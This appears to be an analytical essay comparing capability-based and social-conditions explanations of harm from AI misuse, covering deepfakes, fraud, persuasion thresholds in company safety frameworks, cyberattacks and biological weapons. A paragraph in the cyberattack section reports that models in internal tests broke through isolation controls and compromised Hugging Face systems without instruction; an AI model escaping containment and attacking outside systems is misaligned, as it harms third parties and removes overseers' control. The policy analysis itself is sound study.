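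The best comparison of AI fakes with other falsehoods is *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), which covers 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a Community Note that other users had rated helpful. The notes identified AI-made content in 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3 percent. A language model rated how believable each post would be to a general audience and how much harm it could do if people believed it and acted on it.

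| Rating | AI-made posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Low believability | 77% | 62% |
| High believability | about 6% | about 6% |
| Low potential for harm | 38% | 28% |
| High potential for harm | about 5% | about 5% |

AI-made posts nevertheless received 16 percent more reposts than other misleading posts, after adjustment for subject, tone, media type and the author's follower count. Nearly a fifth of the AI-made posts were about entertainment, twice the share among the others. Across all the posts, those with medium believability were reposted less than those with low believability. People evidently share many fakes because they are striking or funny, so view and repost counts overstate how many people were deceived.

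This result counts against the capability view, though it has limits. A fake that fooled everyone would have received no note, so the most convincing ones are missing. Three trained people largely agreed with the model's ratings, but they were also judging what an audience might believe, and the study did not survey the audience itself. The data end before the lifelike videos of late 2025, and some viewers appeared to believe the fake Ukrainian soldiers. The ratings also don't account for where readers live, so the study cannot test whether the same fake is more believable in a distrustful country.

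Other evidence supports that part of the conditions view only indirectly, since nobody measured how many Slovaks believed the recording of Šimečka. Distrust can also lead people to reject the truth. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes Sudanese social media users dismissing real material as deepfakes, and warns that comments don't reliably show what people believe.

### Where damage followed conditions, and where it did not

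When a fake can do harm only if a crowd acts on it, the damage seems to depend mainly on social conditions. AI videos became far more common in Bangladesh between its two elections, but the arson there and the riots in Britain followed falsehoods that could be made without AI. Police inaction in Bangladesh and deprivation in Britain explain more of the damage than better AI tools do.

This pattern fails for sexual deepfakes, and child abuse material is the clearest example. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material. The charity assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Analysts may have become better at finding them, but neither that nor any change in society could plausibly account for a 260-fold increase. The number of fakes is close to a measure of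 harm here, although one victim may appear in many videos.

The pattern also fails when a fake has to deceive only one person, as in the Arup fraud. The relevant conditions there were the company's payment rules, which national measures of trust or polarization would not capture.

### Too few cases

Many explanations will fit 19 cases that differ in wealth, language, law and platform. Researchers also chose most of the cases because something alarming had happened, so they are a poor sample of the usual effects of AI fakes.

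Statistical studies of many countries avoid some of these problems. *Fake news* covers more than 150 countries from 2000 to 2017 and finds that disinformation spread by political actors on social media increased domestic terrorism, partly by increasing polarization. *A comparative study of online disinformation and offline protests* covers 125 countries from 2000 to 2019. Its results are mixed, but it also finds that disinformation affects protests partly through polarization. The effect is clearer within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

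Bertani, Cortese and colleagues (2026), in *Socioeconomic Determinants of the COVID-19 Infodemics*, studied links to unreliable news sources on Twitter in 37 countries during the pandemic. Exposure to these sources fluctuated less in countries with stronger institutions, with a correlation of −0.30 in 2020 and −0.44 in 2021, though only the 2021 correlation was clearly distinguishable from chance. This doesn't show that exposure was lower in those countries, since a steady level can still be high. Their measure of institutions is also one axis of a map that software generated from 20 indicators, and the axes of such maps have no fixed meaning.

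These three studies make it more plausible that falsehoods do more damage where people are already divided. But all three use data from before generative AI became cheap and good, so they cannot be used to compare the effect of social conditions with that of better tools.

### Conditions chosen after the outcome

It is easy to find a bad social condition in any country where something went wrong, and someone who already knows the outcome can choose a measure that fits it. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) cites a survey in which 45 percent of Singaporeans and 30 percent of Americans trusted the news. On that measure Singapore should suffer less, but Singaporeans reported losing almost twice as much per person to scams in 2025 as Americans did. If we compare companies' legal duties and the trend in losses instead, Singapore does better than the United States, as the conditions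 view predicts.

Explanations of why some elections saw little harm from deepfakes have the same weakness. CIVICUS suggests that public awareness and preparation by platforms, regulators and civic groups may have limited deepfakes in 2024, but warns against treating these as definitive explanations. Most countries had some of each, so these factors could be used to explain almost any election that saw little harm.

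A fairer test uses conditions named in advance, as Humprecht and colleagues did in 2020. Their country ranking has a mixed record. The United States, ranked most vulnerable, tied with India for the most incidents in 2024, but nobody has shown that the fakes changed votes. Britain, in the resilient group, had the riots. Belgium, also in that group, had a spike in exposure to unreliable news in early 2021, and Bertani and colleagues found the same pattern in Haiti and Venezuela. The ranking was meant to predict exposure to disinformation rather than riots, but its record suggests that national conditions are better at explaining harm afterwards than at predicting it.

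Those who hold the capability view also made predictions. Raza recalls that the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the two years after 2024. As capability forecasters expected, better tools produced more fakes, but Raza reports no documented case of a deepfake video deciding an election in 2024.

### Conditions that AI may worsen

The example with two countries treats capability and vulnerability as independent, but AI fakes could make a country more vulnerable by eroding trust or deepening polarization. Suppose the second year's better tools also raise Country B's vulnerability from 4 to 5, so its harm is 15 instead of 12. A researcher comparing the countries that year would attribute the fivefold difference in harm to social conditions, although AI had caused part of it.

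The two studies that trace disinformation through polarization to terrorism and protests suggest that this can happen with older falsehoods, and so does Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment with the Obama deepfake.

The timing in these cases mostly suggests that AI did not cause the low trust or polarization. Trust was already low in Slovakia and Romania, and polarization was already high in the United States, before good AI tools became cheap. Denmark has the highest use of generative AI in the EU, yet Danes trust their institutions far more than Romanians trust theirs. That gap probably predates the tools, so the comparison cannot rule out that AI has begun to narrow it. Researchers could test this by repeating the same trust surveys over several years in countries with high and low exposure to AI fakes, and checking whether trust falls faster where exposure is higher.

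## What this means for threat models of AI misuse

AI companies have to decide which kinds of misuse to guard against before they release a model, usually without knowing where people will misuse it. Many of them rely on a safety framework, a public document that describes the abilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them, and what they will do if a model has one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The best-known thresholds describe the model but not the place where people use it. For synthetic media, that is a serious omission if social conditions determine how much damage a fake does.

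### How a capability threshold works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is a good example. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines the smallest set of abilities the model would need, which it calls a critical capability level. Before releasing a new model, it tests how close the model comes to each level, with a lower alert threshold for early warning. If a model reaches a level, the company protects it better against theft, adds safeguards such as refusals and account monitoring, and writes a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

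A model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable, even in a country where a crude fake could start a riot. The company considers outside factors only after a model has reached a level. These include how many people will get access, whether rivals offer the same ability with weaker safeguards, and how often similar misuse has happened before, and they can make a capable model acceptable.

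Google's capability thresholds for misuse cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. People used Grok to undress women in photos on X, which required none of these abilities. Google has separate rules for other abuse, including sexual deepfakes, so the misuse with the clearest evidence of damage is outside its thresholds. Raman and colleagues include nonconsensual sexual images and child abuse material among their intolerable risks. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and warn that focusing on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities distracts from hazards that already exist.

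### Persuasion in the frameworks

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion, and graded each from low to critical. In April 2025, the company replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others objecting.

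The new framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly, since opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back. The 2024 elections also give some support to the decision not to track it, because nobody has shown that AI fakes changed a result. But chatbots did shift voters' opinions in experiments. If AI persuasion has had little effect on elections, one likely reason is that few voters discuss politics with a chatbot, and that could change without any improvement in the models.

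Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. To test for this, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI. It then compares how attitudes and behavior change in each group. The tests measure both how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries.

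The April 2026 version still labels this level "exploratory". It recommends moderately strong protection against theft but nothing stronger, because manipulation would do its harm slowly and societies can defend themselves. This is close to the conditions view, but the framework does not specify which societies can. The argument works better for Britain than for Bangladesh, where a ban on deceptive AI content went unenforced.

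European rules have since brought persuasion back into OpenAI's documents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk since July 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy the code and a Californian law, therefore covers influence operations and election interference. The framework sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing before release.

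That argument is reasonable, because a test of a model's persuasiveness does not show who will hear the message. But OpenAI can only monitor people who use its services, so it cannot see an operator who runs an open model on a private computer. Extra training can make such a model about as persuasive as a commercial one.

OpenAI is revising its main framework again. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching OpenAI's critical thresholds. OpenAI promised changes to monitoring, containment and training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but did not mention persuasion. The tracked categories had not changed by November 17, when OpenAI assessed its newest models for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

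### Risk as a chain of steps

A threat model can instead start from the damage and ask what has to happen first. Somebody has to attempt the misuse, the attempt has to reach people, those people have to act on it, and their action has to cause damage, some of which the victims may recover. The expected loss is then:

attempts × chance of reaching people × chance that they act × damage per event − what victims recover

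In a hypothetical comparison, Country A has a lively online culture and strong institutions. Country B has fewer people who make fakes, but fakes spread easily there and people have few other sources of information.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt reaches people who could act on it | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chance that they act on it | 0.05 | 0.25 |
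| Damaging events per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Damaging events if attempts double | 0.2 | 2 |

Country B has a fifth as many attempts as Country A but ten times as many damaging events, so anyone who allocated help by counting fakes would send it to the wrong country. When a cheaper tool doubles the number of attempts, Country A has one more damaging event every ten years, and Country B has one more every year. If each event costs $1 million, and victims recover 60 percent of their losses in Country A and 10 percent in Country B, the yearly unrecovered loss before the doubling is $40,000 in Country A and $900,000 in Country B.

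The example assumes that the additional fakes are as likely to reach people as the old ones. Simon and Altay would dispute this, because people's attention is limited. If twice as many fakes compete for the same attention, each may have half the chance of reaching anyone, and Country B would still have one event a year. But more realistic fakes may also make people more likely to act, as the fabricated video call did at Arup. If attempts and the chance of acting both doubled, Country B would have four events a year. Much of the disagreement between the capability view and the conditions view is therefore about which of these terms better tools change, and by how much.

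Sexual deepfakes reverse the ranking. Posting one in public is itself the harm, so the chance that it reaches people and the chance that they act on it are both close to 1. Country A would have about 100 harmful events a year and Country B about 20. Because the number of attempts matters most here, cheap tools could multiply cases even in South Korea, which has capable police.

Few real values are available for these terms. The British figures for 2025 cannot be used to calculate the share of scam attempts that succeed. Regulators could calculate it if they required banks to report attempts and confirmed fraud in the same way.

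Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered this difficulty in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They find thresholds based on likelihood and damage more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. This is sensible for a company that must decide on a release soon. But the company must still estimate how much damage a given capability would do, and for synthetic media that damage will vary between countries.

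### Who can change each term

| | Attempts | Reaching people | Chance that they act | Damage and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Fees, identity checks, refusals | Little, unless it also runs the platform | Watermarks that help others detect fakes | Little |
| Platform | Closing abusive accounts | Recommendations, removal | Labels and corrections | Quick removal of sexual images |
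| Bank | Closing accounts that criminals use | Little | Name checks, warnings | Payment delays, refunds |
| Government | Prosecution | Legal duties on platforms and telephone companies | Fast, credible denials | Police, courts, help for victims |

Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the number of damaging events, so it makes sense to intervene where halving is easiest. If Country B lowered the chance that people act from 0.25 to Country A's 0.05, its damaging events would fall from 1 to 0.2. To achieve the same result, a developer would have to stop 16 of the 20 attempts, which is difficult when people can switch to another tool.

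Some measures also reduce losses less than they seem to. When a British bank reimburses a customer, the loss moves from the customer to the banks, and the criminal keeps the money. Reimbursement reduces total losses only if it leads banks to stop more payments. Freezing the criminal's account before the money leaves it reduces losses directly.

Developers can act quickly and in every country at once. Governments can influence every term, but countries with weak courts and police will find that hardest and need it most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch from a three-round survey of 272 experts. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and held developers, governments and regulators most responsible for reducing them.

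### The case for restricting models

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Anderljung and Julian Hazell divide misuse into a chain of steps, much like the formula. They point out that restricting a capability usually prevents legitimate uses too, but they think a restriction is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and it can be targeted.

Restrictions on fake nudes pass this test. The harm is serious, police and courts act long after the image has spread, and a company can block edits that undress a real person without losing much that its users need. Restrictions on political persuasion are harder to target, because the same tool that helps a troll group write posts also helps a small party translate its leaflets. A strict ban on cloning politicians' voices would have blocked the fake Biden robocall, but also the speech that Imran Khan's party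 made with a clone of his voice while he was in prison.

OpenAI has called for mandatory, capability-based national safety rules in the United States. Such rules would suit dangers that depend on a model's capability. If legislators applied them to synthetic media, a company could comply with every threshold while its cheapest image tool caused most of the harm.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out how to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. In its framework, researchers identify the threat, establish how serious it is without the model and what defenses exist, and then look for evidence that the model makes it worse. They also consider how easily defenses could adapt and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most existing studies of misuse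 answered too few of these questions to show how much risk open models add.

The frameworks already use some of this reasoning. Google counts only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI in its misuse levels. OpenAI asks whether a model gives beginners meaningfully more help with a biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021 did.

How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. Google allows its staff to consider whether a rival's model already offers the same ability with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds little risk. Each company could truthfully say this about its own product while the industry as a whole made the harm much worse. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline, which later improvements cannot raise.

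### The case for strengthening societies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did, and that policy should concentrate on resilience. They place the main defenses against misuse downstream of the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a scammer, but an email provider can see that the sender is contacting thousands of strangers, and a bank can question any resulting payment. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies makes society depend on those companies never failing.

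The fraud figures give some support to the argument that threat models should focus on social conditions rather than model capability, since reported losses changed very differently across countries whose criminals could use the same tools. The argument is less convincing where institutions are weak. A country can't build honest police and trusted courts before its next election, but a company can restrict a tool within days, as X did with Grok.

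Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about downstream defenses also depends on there being a later step at which someone can stop the misuse before it does harm. A scammer needs a bank and a propagandist needs an audience, but a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate needs only a group chat, and the harm is done before anyone else can intervene.

### The case for doing both

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues argue for combining restrictions on models with measures that reduce the harm a capability does once it is widespread. They accept that restrictions can work, but expect them to work less well over time, because the cost of reproducing a given capability keeps falling and more developers can reach it. Societies could also make harmful uses less likely, defend against those that occur, and help victims recover. Election manipulation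 is one of the paper's examples.

Restrictions and adaptation can support each other. If a company delays a new voice tool for six months, banks have time to stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but the delay is wasted if they do nothing. Timing is also a problem for Bernardi and colleagues' approach, because a delay long enough for a British bank may be far too short for a Sudanese newsroom.

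OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies similar reasoning to hacking. The company describes a "defender's window", a short period when defenders of computer systems can use advanced AI before attackers have equally good tools. It wants governments to help modernize defenses and to impose security duties on developers, companies that run models, and their users. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the models that defenders would use, but the argument still holds if the most capable models stay restricted for long enough.

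For synthetic media, doing both could mean adjusting safeguards by place and date. Before an election in a country with few fact-checkers, a company could limit realistic videos of the candidates, assign staff who speak the local languages, and give independent researchers data on attempted misuse. It could relax the limits afterwards. This would mean more work for the company and a real risk of bias, since someone would have to decide which countries count as fragile. Governments in those countries might also demand limits that mainly hurt the opposition.

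### Cyberattacks

The case for social conditions is strongest where people could do much the same harm without AI, such as by typing a false name into a social media post. Serious hacking requires skill that few people have, so a model that supplies it should matter more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models have the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

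Such a model could make attacks both more frequent and more likely to succeed. The defenses it overcomes are among the conditions that used to protect targets. A researcher comparing organizations before and after such tools became widespread would therefore expect capability to predict harm better than it has for election fakes.

Social conditions would still matter, because some organizations fix flaws within hours and others leave them open for years. OpenAI itself, in its policy paper, blames decades-old problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. The same models also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. This could widen the gap between careful and careless organizations, which would fit the idea that capability and conditions multiply each other's effects. Researchers could test this by comparing losses to cyberattacks in several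 countries over time with how quickly organizations in each one install security updates.

One recent attack does not fit a threat model of misuse. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's models broke through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, so the relevant conditions were those inside the laboratory, not the polarization, poverty and distrust that help explain why people misuse a tool.

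### Biological weapons

The evidence from synthetic media applies least to biological weapons, because a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make such a weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance of a year without a success is about 99 percent. If AI raised each person's chance tenfold, a year without a success would still be about 90 percent likely. If each success killed a million people, though, expected deaths would rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a year. These numbers are also invented, but they show that counting past incidents, as researchers have done with fakes, would probably miss a large increase in risk.

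Companies therefore have to test what the models can do. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2's biological and chemical capabilities as high, one step below critical. SecureBio, an independent testing group, found in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model was highly capable but not a distinct step up from its predecessors. It also found that one layer of safeguards was weak in an early version, and OpenAI strengthened that layer before release. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused the requests that revealed the weakness throughout.

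These tests measure knowledge, but a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. The main uncertainty is whether a chatbot can replace that skill. OpenAI gives nuclear weapons less attention because information alone does not provide fissile material. Governments and suppliers can maintain similar physical barriers for biology, for example by having companies that sell custom DNA check their orders. These barriers are conditions in the sense that they exist apart from the AI, but a survey of trust or polarization would not measure them.

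A country's institutions protect it less against biological weapons than against fraud. An attacker can choose the place with the laxest controls, and an infectious disease crosses borders. Good hospitals and fast vaccine production would still reduce the number of deaths, but nobody can reimburse the victims. Google's framework describes defenses against some of these weapons as difficult to build. Google expects automated defense and social adaptation to help against cyberattacks, and considers social defenses viable against manipulation. The framework nevertheless recommends the same level of security against model theft for all three risks.

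Raman and colleagues caution that estimates of rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may yield only a very broad range. The formula is therefore least useful where the stakes are highest, and capability thresholds are easier to defend for biology than for propaganda. Saeri and colleagues' experts drew a similar distinction. They ranked false information among the five most severe risks if nobody takes further precautions. Even with practical precautions, they put the chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years above 10 percent. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. False information was not among the five risks that stayed above 10 percent. These percentages summarize opinions, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against.
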